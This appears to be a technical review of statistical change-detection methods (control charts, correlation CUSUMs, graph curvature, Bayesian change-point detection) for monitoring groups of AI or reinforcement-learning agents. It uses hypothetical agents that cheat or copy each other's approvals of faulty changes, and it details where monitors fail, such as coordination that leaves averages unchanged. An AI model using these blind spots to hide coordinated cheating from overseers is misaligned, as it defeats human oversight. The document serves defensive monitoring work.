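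Sₜ = 0 if Cₜ ≤ k, and otherwise Sₜ = (Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)(1 − k/Cₜ).

At each step, the chart adds the new readings to the running list S and measures the length of S, using the same distance as T². If the length is k or less, the chart resets S to zero. Otherwise, it reduces the length by k without changing the direction of S. The chart raises an alarm when the resulting length exceeds h.

*The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data* (Wu, 2006) uses Crosier's settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5.485, which give an ARL0 of 200 for two variables. In the two-agent example, the opposite shifts have a length of √20, or about 4.47. Ignoring noise, S has a length of 3.97 after one reading and 7.94 after two, so the chart signals on the second. The shared shift adds only 0.53 to the length of S per reading, so the chart signals on the eleventh.

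The multivariate EWMA, or MEWMA, first averages the readings over time and then measures the distance:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, with an alarm when [(2 − λ)/λ] zₜ′ Σ⁻¹ zₜ exceeds a limit.

*A multivariate exponentially weighted moving average control chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) introduced the MEWMA chart and found its average run lengths similar to those of multivariate CUSUM charts. *A Comparison on the MRL Performances of Optimal MEWMA and Optimal MCUSUM* (Khoo, Teh and colleagues, 2011) compared median run lengths, because a few very long runs can distort an average. Both charts were tuned for a shift of size 1 in two variables, with an in-control median of 370 readings. For that shift, the median was 11 readings for the MEWMA and 10 for Crosier's MCUSUM. For a shift of size 0.5, the medians were 38 and 39.

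Shift size here means joint distance from the baseline, so the opposite shifts in the example have size 4.47 and the shared shift has size 1.03. The next table gives average run lengths for T², from *Multivariate JS Control Chart* (Yu, 2010), and for a MEWMA with λ = 0.1, from *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018). All four charts have an ARL0 of about 200.

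| Size of shift | T², 3 variables | MEWMA, 3 variables | T², 10 variables | MEWMA, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127.9 | 31.9 | 159.3 | 48.5 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 11.2 | 92.5 | 15.9 |
| 1.5 | 20.7 | 6.7 | 45.0 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

With ten variables, the MEWMA is faster for every shift in the table. T² wins only for the largest shift in three variables.

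*Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance* (2022) notes that Hotelling's and Crosier's charts look for shifts in all directions. They would therefore raise an alarm as readily if every agent improved as if every agent got worse. An operator who worries only about a rise in errors can detect it sooner with a chart that ignores improvements.

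These charts also assume that successive readings are independent. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) justifies this by citing the long gaps between factory inspections, but agents that build on their earlier work may have no such gaps. In Wu's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between each variable's successive readings cut the ARL0 of Crosier's chart from 200 to 22 and the MEWMA's to 26. A correlation of −0.5 raised them to about 4,600 and 1,800. After Wu reset the limits to restore an ARL0 of about 200 under the positive correlation, Crosier's chart took 81 readings to detect a shift that would have taken 34 with independent data, and the MEWMA took 115 instead of 29.

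### Coordination that leaves every average unchanged

Suppose the two agents start out independent and then begin copying each other, so their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Each agent keeps its usual mean and variance, so its own chart can't reveal the change.

T² does little better. Its expected value is 2 both before and after the change. Extreme values become somewhat more common, which shortens the average wait for an alarm from 200 readings to about 53. The opposite change is much easier to detect. If the baseline correlation is 0.9 and the agents become independent, T² raises an alarm after about three readings, because large differences between the agents were rare before the change.

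To detect new coordination, the operator has to chart the dependence itself. For a rise in correlation from 0 to ρ, the log-likelihood ratio in CUSUM's general form is

−½ ln(1 − ρ²) + [ρx₁x₂ − ½ρ²(x₁² + x₂²)]/(1 − ρ²).

The product x₁x₂ is positive when both agents are on the same side of their averages, so agreement pushes the total up. After the change, the average step is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.14 for ρ = 0.5. With an ARL0 of 200, the approximation log γ / D gives a delay of about 6 readings for ρ = 0.9 and about 37 for ρ = 0.5.

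The same approach works for the two software reviewers. Copying raised the share of faulty changes that both approve from 1% to 10%. A CUSUM of that share with an ARL0 of 1,000 faulty changes would detect the copying after about 48 faulty changes. To use this chart, someone would have to find out later which changes were faulty.

For larger groups, an operator can estimate the covariance matrix from recent readings and chart a summary of it, such as the determinant. The determinant falls from 1 to 0.19 when the correlation between two agents rises from 0 to 0.9. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* also lists EWMA charts that track variances, including one that tracks means and variances together.

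Two agents' answer lengths can become more correlated without the agents copying each other or having any contact. If requests become more varied in difficulty, both agents will write long answers to the hard ones and short answers to the easy ones, which raises the correlation. The operator can reduce this problem by predicting each answer's length from the difficulty of the request and charting the difference between the actual and predicted lengths.

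### Charting the interaction graph

A graph joins two agents with an edge only if they interact or agree strongly. An operator can build one from messages, shared files or similar actions, and then chart a number that summarises its shape.

*GeomHerd* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a graph to look for early signs of herding, in which traders imitate each other instead of relying on their own information. The paper describes traders built on language models, but its main results come from a market model from physics, in which each trader responds to a private signal, the average action of its neighbours and random noise. The researchers ran the model with 66 traders and four assets, 80 times at each of five levels of imitation. Of these runs, 240 were above the threshold for herding and 160 were below it.

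Every ten steps, the program joined two traders with an edge if they had taken the same action in more than half of the previous 100 steps. It then calculated the Ollivier-Ricci curvature of each edge,

κ = 1 − W/d,

where d is the length of the edge and W is the cost of rearranging one trader's neighbourhood to match the other's. The curvature is high when two traders have nearly the same neighbours, and negative when an edge bridges two separate groups. As traders copy each other, their neighbourhoods merge, so the average curvature of the positive edges should rise. A one-sided CUSUM looked for that rise, and a second detector looked for a growing share of bridges.

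The study measured each detector's lead, the number of steps between its alarm and when the traders' alignment crossed a fixed level. It also tested detectors that use only prices or returns.

| Detector | Herding runs with an alarm | Other runs with an alarm | Median lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph curvature, sensitive setting | 52% | 76% | 272 |
| Graph curvature, strict setting | 4% | 7% | 178 |
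| Bridges between groups | 65% | 81% | 318 |
| Spread of returns (CSAD) | 100% | 68% | 180 |
| Curvature of a price-correlation graph | 95% | 55% | 80 |
| Price-graph energy (Lap-CSAD) | 85% | 23% | −42 |

The abstract reports the lead of 272 steps, but at that setting the alarm was more common in runs without herding than in runs with it. The same was true at all 25 settings of the curvature detector that the researchers tried. Herding runs made up 60% of all runs but only about half of those with an alarm, so an alarm was slight evidence against herding.

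Yang and colleagues argue that the strict setting looks no better than chance because it so rarely raises an alarm, and that the right measure is the lead among runs with an alarm. But a long lead is of little use if the alarm doesn't help predict herding. The simple spread of returns gave about the same lead as the strict setting and distinguished the two kinds of run much better.

The researchers also tested curvature on a physics model of flocking with 600 particles. Curvature separated ordered from disordered flocks almost perfectly, but they measured it as the particles aligned, too late for a warning. The CUSUM with its market settings raised no alarm in any of the 100 flocking runs, because flocks align within about 50 steps while herding takes 200 to 300. Curvature can evidently measure coordination, but the study doesn't show that it gives early warning.

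### The problem of dimension

A covariance matrix for p agents has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 55 for ten agents and 5,050 for 100. The operator has to estimate all of them in Phase I. Calculating T² requires the inverse of the estimated matrix, which exists only if there are more baseline readings than agents.

The baseline needs many more readings than there are agents. With ten agents and known means and covariances, T² averages 10 while the process is in control, and the limit for an ARL0 of 200 is 25.2. If the operator estimates the means and covariances from 20 baseline readings, T² averages 24.9, and more than a third of in-control readings cross the limit. With 100 baseline readings, false alarms are still about four times as frequent as intended.

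Even with a perfect baseline, the agents that haven't changed add noise that hides a change in a few others. If one of several independent agents shifts by one standard deviation, the joint distance is 1 however large the group is. Knoth reports that T² takes an average of 41.9 readings to detect this shift with two variables and 92.5 with ten. The MEWMA with λ = 0.1 slows down less, from 10.1 readings to 15.9. A chart of the group's plain average is affected more, because in a group of 100, a shift of one standard deviation in one agent moves the average by only a tenth of the average's standard deviation.

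### Taking the maximum or the sum

An operator can avoid estimating the covariance matrix by running a CUSUM on each agent and combining the totals. A maximum rule raises an alarm when the largest total reaches a threshold, and a sum rule raises one when the sum of the totals reaches a higher threshold.

Mei (2010) proposed the sum in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* and proved that it asymptotically minimises the detection delay for every possible combination of affected streams. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) tested it with an ARL0 of about 5,000 on 100 independent streams, some of which shifted by one standard deviation. The table shows the average number of readings until the alarm.

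| Streams that shift | Maximum | Sum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The maximum is twice as fast as the sum when one stream shifts, the two are about equally fast when five shift, and the sum is more than twice as fast when all 100 shift. The thresholds, 12.8 for the maximum and 88.5 for the sum, explain why. A shifted stream adds about 0.5 per reading, so it reaches 12.8 on its own in about 26 readings. The sum includes noise from the 99 unchanged streams, so its threshold has to be much higher. Mei's proof concerns the limit in which false alarms become extremely rare and the threshold is so high that this noise hardly matters. An ARL0 of 5,000 is evidently far from that limit.

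The mixture is Xie and Siegmund's own method, a compromise that assumes a fraction p₀ of the streams will shift. For each possible change point, it calculates U, the sum of a stream's readings since that point divided by the square root of their number. Each stream then contributes

log[1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2)],

with negative values of U counted as zero. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with U = 1 contributes 0.06 and a stream with U = 4 contributes 5.7, so the unremarkable streams nearly drop out of the total. The table uses p₀ = 0.1, and the method works fairly well even when the true fraction is quite different. Guessing too high seems to cost less than guessing too low.

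The mixture has to search over possible change points, which requires storing past data. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) considers this too slow for monitoring very many streams over long periods. The mixture also assumes that all affected streams shift at the same time. Mei's sum allows them to shift at different times, so it may suit behaviour that spreads from agent to agent, like the cheating in Vaid's networks.

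All three rules use each agent's own record, so none is designed to detect when one reviewer starts copying another. To detect copying, the operator can apply the maximum rule to pairs of agents, with a correlation CUSUM for each pair. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so keeping the overall false-alarm rate unchanged raises the threshold by at most ln 4,950, or 8.5. The higher threshold delays detection by about 10 more readings if the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, and by about 59 more if it rises only to 0.5.

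### Tracing an alarm to particular agents

Under the maximum rule, the agent whose total crossed the threshold is the obvious one to investigate. Under the sum rule, the operator can rank the agents by their totals, but some unchanged agents will have fairly high totals by chance. For a CUSUM in log-likelihood form, the probability that an unchanged agent's total exceeds b at a given moment is at most e⁻ᵇ. In a group of 100, about one unchanged agent could therefore have a total above 4.6, so a total of 5 is only weak evidence that an agent has changed.

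An alarm from a T² chart is harder to trace. A standard method splits T² into the first agent's squared deviation and the part of the second agent's deviation that the first doesn't predict. In the opposite-shift example, agent 1's deviation is 1, which contributes 1. Given the correlation of 0.9, agent 2's deviation would be expected to be about 0.9, but it is −1. The gap is 1.9 and its usual variance is 0.19, so it contributes 1.9²/0.19, or 19. Starting with agent 2 also gives 1 and 19. Nearly all of the alarm comes from the disagreement between the agents, and the calculation can't identify which of them caused it.

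The split can also implicate an agent that hasn't changed. If only agent 2 moves up by one standard deviation, T² is 5.26. If the split starts with agent 1, it attributes all of this to agent 2. If it starts with agent 2, it attributes only 1 to agent 2 and the other 4.26 to agent 1, whose reading now looks too low given agent 2's. Ten agents can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, so an operator could find very different explanations for the same alarm. Khoo and colleagues list identifying the responsible variables as a subject for further work.

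Crosier's chart keeps an entry for each agent in its list S, and the signs of the entries show which agents moved up and which moved down. Separate CUSUMs also give a rough date for when each agent's change began. If a behaviour is spreading, the operator can start looking for its source among the agents with the earliest dates, but should check those dates against the record of which agents saw each other's work.

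## What does Bayesian online change-point detection add?

Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) gives a probability for every possible date on which a change began, while a CUSUM gives only a rough idea of the date. Operators can also use BOCPD without having to decide in advance what size of change to look for, which a CUSUM requires. Most later work builds on the version in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu reached the same idea independently that year.

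Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) tracks rₜ, the number of readings since the distribution last changed. Because rₜ is unknown, BOCPD keeps a probability for each possible value and updates all of them with every reading.

### The recursion

The update uses two inputs. The hazard, H, is the chance that a change follows any given reading. It can depend on how long the current stretch has lasted, but the simplest choice is a constant hazard, which means assuming that changes come at random, on average 1/H readings apart. The predictive probability, πₜ(r), is the probability of the new reading given only the last r readings, because older readings came from a different distribution.

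Let Jₜ(r) be the joint probability that the first t readings came out as they did and that the time since the last change is now r. Suppose this time was r after the previous reading. The new reading then has probability πₜ(r). Afterwards the stretch either continues, with probability 1 − H, and the time grows by one, or it ends, with probability H, and the time returns to zero. Multiplying these probabilities gives

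Jₜ(r + 1) = Jₜ₋₁(r) πₜ(r) (1 − H),

Jₜ(0) = H Σᵣ Jₜ₋₁(r) πₜ(r).

The second line is a sum because a stretch of any length can end. Dividing each J by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

### Twenty honest rounds, then cheating

In this example, an agent either cheats or doesn't in each round, and the hazard is 0.01. Under a uniform prior, every cheating rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start of a stretch. After r rounds of the stretch with s cheats, the predictive probability of cheating in the next round is (s + 1)/(r + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/22, or about 4.5%, after 20 honest rounds.

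Suppose the agent is honest for the first 20 rounds. If those rounds form a single stretch, the probability of 20 honest rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 20/21 = 1/21. The probability of no change over that stretch is 0.99²⁰, or 0.818, so J₂₀(20) is 0.818/21, or 0.0389. After 20 rounds of the recursion, the J values sum to 0.0414, so the probability that nothing has changed is 0.0389/0.0414, or 94%. The case r = 0 has a probability of 1%, and the remaining 5% is spread over earlier change points.

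In round 21 the agent cheats. The probability of this was 4.5% if nothing had changed and 50% if a new stretch had just begun. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of the two cases gives 0.941 × 0.0455 = 0.0428 and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the total over all values of r is 0.054. Multiplying each product by 0.99 and dividing by the total lowers the probability of no change from 94% to 78% and raises the probability of a change just before round 21 from 1% to 9%. The table continues the calculation with a cheat in every round.

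| Round | Outcome | Predicted chance of a cheat | No change since the start | Last change within the past five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Honest | 6% | 94% | 2% |
| 21 | Cheat | 5% | 78% | 16% |
| 22 | Cheat | 17% | 40% | 54% |
| 23 | Cheat | 44% | 11% | 82% |
| 24 | Cheat | 67% | 3% | 89% |

### Turning the probabilities into an alarm

Adams and MacKay give no rule for when to raise an alarm. With a constant hazard, the probability that rₜ is zero is useless for this purpose. It equals the hazard after every reading, whatever the data, because it concerns a change that would first show in the next reading.

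A workable rule is to raise an alarm when the probability of a change within the last few readings passes a threshold. With a window of five rounds and a threshold of 50%, the alarm comes in round 22, a detection delay of 1. With a threshold of 80%, it comes in round 23. If the agent had been honest in round 22, the probability would have dropped from 16% to 8%, and the single cheat would not have raised an alarm.

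The operator has to act on the first crossing, because the signal doesn't last. In round 26, the change at round 21 is six rounds old and drops out of the window, so the probability of a recent change falls to 8%, even if the agent has cheated every time. A longer window makes the signal last longer. It is also necessary for detecting subtle changes, because the evidence for them may take dozens of readings to accumulate.

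The operator also can't infer the false alarm rate from a 50% threshold alone. Suppose an agent has long cheated in 5% of rounds, independently, and BOCPD has learned this rate. Two cheats in a row then push the probability of a change past 50%, and this happens by chance about once every 420 rounds. The operator has to calculate or simulate ARL0 for the chosen threshold, just as with CUSUM.

### What an operator gains

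Unlike CUSUM, BOCPD didn't need to be told the usual cheating rate or the rate to detect. It estimated the old rate from the honest rounds and began estimating the new one after the first cheat. It would have worked the same way if an agent that usually cheated had become honest, whereas a one-sided CUSUM detects changes in only one direction.

BOCPD also shows how certain the date of the change is. After round 23, it assigns a 60% probability to a change just before round 21, 13% to just before round 20, and 4% to just before round 22. An operator searching the agents' messages for a cause would start with round 21, then check rounds 20 and 22.

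BOCPD can detect repeated changes without being restarted. After each change, it estimates what is normal from the data collected since then, whereas a CUSUM built around a fixed baseline needs a restart and perhaps a new baseline after each alarm. Adams and MacKay tested BOCPD on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, whose average jumps as the drill passes from one layer of rock to another. The estimated time since the last change dropped to zero at the abrupt jumps.

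When the distributions before and after a change are known, CUSUM already achieves the shortest possible detection delay in Lorden's sense, so BOCPD is mainly useful when they aren't.

### The price: a model and a hazard

The predictive probability has to come from a statistical model. For many common distributions, BOCPD only needs a few running totals for each possible r, such as the number of rounds and the number of cheats. The list of possible values grows by one with each reading. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping values at the far end whose combined probability is below a small threshold, such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per reading roughly constant.

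Choosing the hazard is harder. If the operator in the cheating example had set it to 0.001, the probability of a recent change would have been about 11% after the second cheat, 40% after the third and 71% after the fourth, so the 50% alarm would have come two rounds later. The most accurate hazard can also differ from the true frequency of changes. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) tested a variant of BOCPD with prior chances of a change from 0.001 to 0.25. Accuracy was better at 0.1, which was higher than the true frequency, and higher values also shortened the detection delay.

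A poor model of the readings can do more damage than a poor hazard. For example, it could let one garbled log entry set off an alarm. Suppose the model assumes normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, a long baseline has established their mean as 0, and the prior for the mean after a change has a standard deviation of 3. One reading of 5 is then about 24,000 times as probable under a new stretch as under the old one. With a hazard of 0.01, the odds become about 250 to 1 in favour of a change. If the next reading is back at 0, the probability of a recent change is still about 60%, because BOCPD can treat the outlier as a very short stretch of its own.

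### Making it robust to outliers

Giving the model heavier tails, so that extreme readings are less surprising, barely helps it avoid mistaking an outlier for a change. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018) explains why. Heavier tails make the outlier more probable under both the old stretch and a new one, and the odds of a change depend on the ratio of those two probabilities.

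In ordinary Bayesian updating, a reading has more influence the further it lies from the model's prediction. Their solution makes that influence shrink beyond a certain distance, so the method largely ignores very extreme readings. For a linear regression model, they prove that suitable settings prevent any single outlier from making a change the more probable explanation. They report that, on real data, this cut the share of detected changes that were false from more than 90% to zero.

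The calculations are slow, however. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) presents a robust version that runs more than ten times faster. On the day of the "Twitter flash crash" in April 2013, when share prices briefly plunged and recovered, standard BOCPD found three change points in the Dow Jones index and the new version found none.

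Robustness to outliers can delay detection, because the first reading after a real change can look exactly like an outlier. A monitor that no single reading can trigger needs at least two readings to detect a change. That delay seems worth accepting for noisy scores of an agent's answers, but not when a single event, such as an agent deleting a database, is already an emergency.

### A restarted version with guarantees

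Standard BOCPD has no guarantees on false alarms or detection delay. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) prove guarantees for a simplified version in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In the paper, these probabilities stay fixed for a while and then jump at unknown times.

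The paper's detector tracks which state follows each combination of state and action. It predicts the next state with the counting rule from the cheating example, extended to more than two outcomes. For each possible starting date of the current stretch, it keeps a weight that reflects how well the data since that date fit together. When a later date has more weight than the one in use, the detector signals a change, discards the older data and starts again. A parameter η serves as the hazard, and the paper suggests setting it to about 1/n, where n is the number of readings since the last restart.

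If η is small enough, the probability of any false alarm before the change is at most δ, a level the operator chooses. If η is also large enough, the detector finds the change within a bounded delay with probability at least 1 − δ. When false alarms are rare and the stretch before the change is long, this bound is roughly

2 log(1/δ) / Σ(change in each outcome's probability)².

No detector can have an average delay shorter than about log(1/δ)/D, where D is the divergence that governs CUSUM's delay. Alami and colleagues call their delay optimal in order, meaning up to a constant factor, but that factor depends on how rare the outcome was before the change. Their upper bound on the delay is about twice the minimum for an event whose probability rises from 30% to 50%, and about 37 times the minimum for one that rises from 0.1% to 10%. The actual delay may be much shorter than the bound, but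 the guarantee is weakest for rare misbehaviour that becomes common.

In simulations, a learner that restarted whenever the detector found a change earned nearly as much reward as one that was given all the change times in advance. The paper does not report detection delays for these experiments.

The theory also assumes that the learner's actions don't affect when or how its environment changes. This might be roughly true for a single agent in a changing market. In a group of learning agents, each agent's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so the changes an agent sees may well be responses to its own actions.

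### How BOCPD compares on real data

Van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, asked data scientists to mark abrupt changes in 37 real time series, with five annotators per series. They then ran 13 algorithms and a baseline that never reports a change. The main score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of reported changes that match an annotation) with recall (the share of annotated changes that the algorithm finds).

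With its default settings, BOCPD scored 0.66 on the series with one variable, hardly better than the do-nothing baseline's 0.65. No algorithm beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. With the best settings for each series, BOCPD came first with 0.89. It also came first on the four series with several variables, scoring 0.94.

The second set of scores depends on choosing settings with the right answers already known, and van den Burg and Williams warn that it doesn't reflect practical performance. BOCPD's first place therefore shows that good settings exist for most series, but an operator with a new stream has no obvious way to find them. The early robust method, combined with automatic model selection, scored 0.40 by default and 0.68 with the best settings, well below plain BOCPD.

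Two studies of software speed tests found a similar gap between default and ideal settings. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on data from Oracle, MongoDB and SAP. BOCPD was about average by default and close to the best with ideal settings for each series. On the SAP data, those settings raised its precision from 62% to 97%. Binary segmentation, a much simpler method, performed best overall. It repeatedly splits a complete series in two, so it can't serve as a live monitor without modification.

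*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) includes control charts among the techniques it evaluates. Eleven Mozilla engineers annotated 174 series from tests of the company's software. The table shows F1 scores with default settings, with the best single setting for all the series, and with the best setting for each series.

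| Method | Default | Best single setting | Best setting for each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOCPD | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| EWMA | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Shewhart | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| CUSUM | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

The middle column is the most realistic test of tuning, because an operator could choose one setting from old data and keep it. Its scores are still somewhat generous, since Besbes and colleagues chose the setting on the same series they used for scoring. BOCPD scores far higher than the charts in every column. But Mozilla's existing method, which compares the averages before and after each software version, scored 0.71, and reporting no changes scored 0.41.

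The scoring probably exaggerates BOCPD's lead. A detection counted only if it fell within five data points of an annotated change. BOCPD can detect a change late and still date it correctly, but a chart's alarm is dated to when it went off. A standard CUSUM takes about ten data points to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so many of its correct alarms could have counted as both a false alarm and a miss.

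Results are more mixed in studies that do report delays. In simulations of single changes, *Online Changepoint Detection via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) compared the EWMA with a version of BOCPD that chooses among several models. With the best settings for each, BOCPD had an ARL1 of 4.5 readings and the EWMA 9.8, but the EWMA had the higher F1 score, 0.56 against 0.40. The EWMA's ARL0 was about 71,000. The study doesn't report an ARL0 for BOCPD, so its speed may have come from frequent false alarms.

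*Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested a version of BOCPD built on Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of how readings vary over time. In one of its tests, this version missed every change. CUSUM detected every change, with an average delay of about 2.6 readings, but it raised a false alarm about every 11 readings, so neither method would be a usable monitor at those settings.

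### Noticing that an opponent has switched

Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked on a closely related problem for years. An agent that has learned to beat one opponent may start losing when the opponent changes its policy, so the agent needs to detect the change quickly and choose a new response.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes several detectors. DriftER learns a model of the opponent, uses it to predict the opponent's actions, and tracks the model's error rate to detect when the opponent switches policy. It is guaranteed to detect switches with high probability. MDP-CL learns a second model of the opponent after a set number of rounds and checks whether it resembles the first. Both assume that the opponent keeps its policy fixed while the agent learns the model. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), which proposes its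 own detector based on running prediction errors, challenges this assumption because an opponent may itself be learning. Such an opponent might never keep its policy fixed long enough for the agent to learn a model of it.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) presents Bayes-ToMoP, which comes closer to BOCPD because it also updates probabilities with Bayes' rule. BOCPD estimates the time since the last change, whereas Bayes-ToMoP estimates which policy in a library of known ones the opponent is using. After each game, the agent raises the probability of policies that would explain the result and then plays the best response. It also models what the opponent believes about it, which helps against an opponent that reasons the same way. If the agent's win rate over recent games falls below a threshold, it concludes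 that the opponent has adopted an unknown policy and learns a new response. Measuring the win rate over more games makes this conclusion more reliable but delays it.

The researchers tested Bayes-ToMoP in three two-player games: rock-paper-scissors, a simple soccer game and a pursuit game, the last two on seven-by-seven grids. In soccer, it won 98.2% of games against an opponent that switched among fixed policies. An earlier Bayesian method that doesn't model the opponent's beliefs did slightly better, with 99.4%. Against an opponent that used Bayesian reasoning, Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8% and the earlier method 49.8%. These win rates imply that Bayes-ToMoP recognised policies quickly, but the paper doesn't report how many games it took to detect a switch or how often it raised false alarms. The method also handles only two players.

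BOCPD also assumes a clean jump from one stable distribution to another, which may not hold in a cooperative team. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, whose own detector doesn't use BOCPD, point out that when one agent changes its policy, its teammates' observations and rewards can change too. If the teammates then adapt, a single switch could produce a series of smaller changes.

### Beyond two agents

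*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) tests change detectors in a larger group, but again not BOCPD. It simulates 24 agents facing a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, and compares runs in which the best option switched with runs in which payoffs only drifted. Detector settings that caught nearly every real switch also reported a false one in 60% to 90% of the drifting runs. Raising one detector's threshold until that rate fell to 27% made it miss half of the real switches.

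None of these studies applies BOCPD to the joint behaviour of more than two learning agents, although the literature on modelling other agents is large and such work may exist. The recursion does not rule out this use. For the two software reviewers, each faulty change has four possible outcomes: both approve it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. BOCPD can treat these as four categories and learn a probability for each, which captures the dependence between the reviewers.

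Suppose BOCPD has learned the pattern of two independent reviewers who each approve 10% of faulty changes, and the second then starts copying the first. With a hazard of 0.01 and a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four possible pairs of verdicts, the posterior probability that the pattern has shifted passes 50% after roughly 40 faulty changes. A CUSUM on the same four categories, tuned in advance to detect copying, would need about 21 at an ARL0 of 1,000. The comparison is loose because the two methods' false-alarm rates aren't matched, but BOCPD does have to use some of its readings to learn the new pattern.

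That drawback grows steeply with the size of the group. Ten agents that can each approve or reject have 1,024 possible joint outcomes, and at the start of a new stretch BOCPD would give each outcome a probability of about 0.1%. A new pattern would then have to recur many times before it looked more plausible than the old one. To make the method practical for a large group, an operator would first have to reduce the joint behaviour to a few numbers, such as the share of agents that agree. BOCPD could then detect only changes that affect those numbers.

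## How well do these methods work on reinforcement-learning agents?

Researchers have monitored teams of reinforcement-learning agents mainly by tracking the team's reward and how well each agent's actions match what its teammates would predict.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva used reward to monitor their speaker and listener. They trained the pair for 40,000 episodes and changed the task at episode 20,000. In one scenario, the landmark farthest from the original goal became the new goal. In the other, the landmarks changed from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow. They ran each scenario three times, and the agents kept learning throughout.

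### From reward to alarm

The detector works in three steps. It first averages the team's reward over the last eight episodes. From this average, M, it calculates a moving variance,

Vₑ = β(Mₑ − Mₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁,

where e is the episode and β is 2/3. V is high when the average has been jumping about and low when it has been steady.

The third step is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples without assuming any particular distribution. For every value x, the test finds the share of each sample at or below x. The statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. In the customer-request example, 90% of the first ten counts are 6 or lower, compared with 40% of the second ten. No other value gives a larger gap, so D is 0.5.

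Here, the test compares the latest ten values of V with ten drawn at random from the 15 before them. It raises an alarm when D exceeds √(−ln α / 10), which is 0.923 for the chosen α of 0.0002. With two samples of ten, D is always a multiple of 0.1, so only D = 1 raises an alarm. This happens only when all ten recent values are above all ten sampled earlier values, or all ten are below them.

Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020) introduced this sliding-window test in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*. They assume independent readings and use samples of 30. They accept some false alarms because an alarm in their system only makes a classifier retrain on recent data, which they argue does no harm. False alarms are a bigger problem when a person has to investigate them.

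Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared the full detector with one version that skips the variance step and another that tests raw reward. The table shows averages over three runs, with delays measured in episodes.

| Change | Detector | Detection delay | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Full | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward | No variance step | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
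| Reward | Raw reward | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Colours | Full | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Colours | No variance step | 52 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
| Colours | Raw reward | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that the full detector best balances speed and stability, but an operator using it after the reward change would have investigated about 11 false alarms before the first correct one. The number of alarms was about the same before and after each change, so the operator could hardly have told from the alarm log alone that anything happened at episode 20,000.

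### Could the delays be coincidence?

A detector that raises alarms often will soon raise one after any event. Without the variance step, the detector raised about 300 alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. If the alarms came at random, the average wait from episode 20,000 to the next alarm would be 67 episodes even if the task had stayed the same. The measured delays were 52 and 104 episodes.

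Under the same assumption, the probability that three runs would have an average delay this short by chance is 42% for the colour change and 84% for the reward change. These delays are therefore no evidence that the detector responded to either change.

The full detector raised an alarm about every 1,900 episodes in the reward runs and every 2,400 in the colour runs. If those alarms came at random, the chance of an average delay as short as 251 episodes in the reward runs would be about 0.8%, and the chance of one as short as 262 in the colour runs would be about 0.5%, so the full detector probably responded to something. For raw reward, if episodes are independent, the test should raise about 0.2 false alarms per 20,000 episodes, or about one across the six runs after the change. It raised two, which chance could easily explain.

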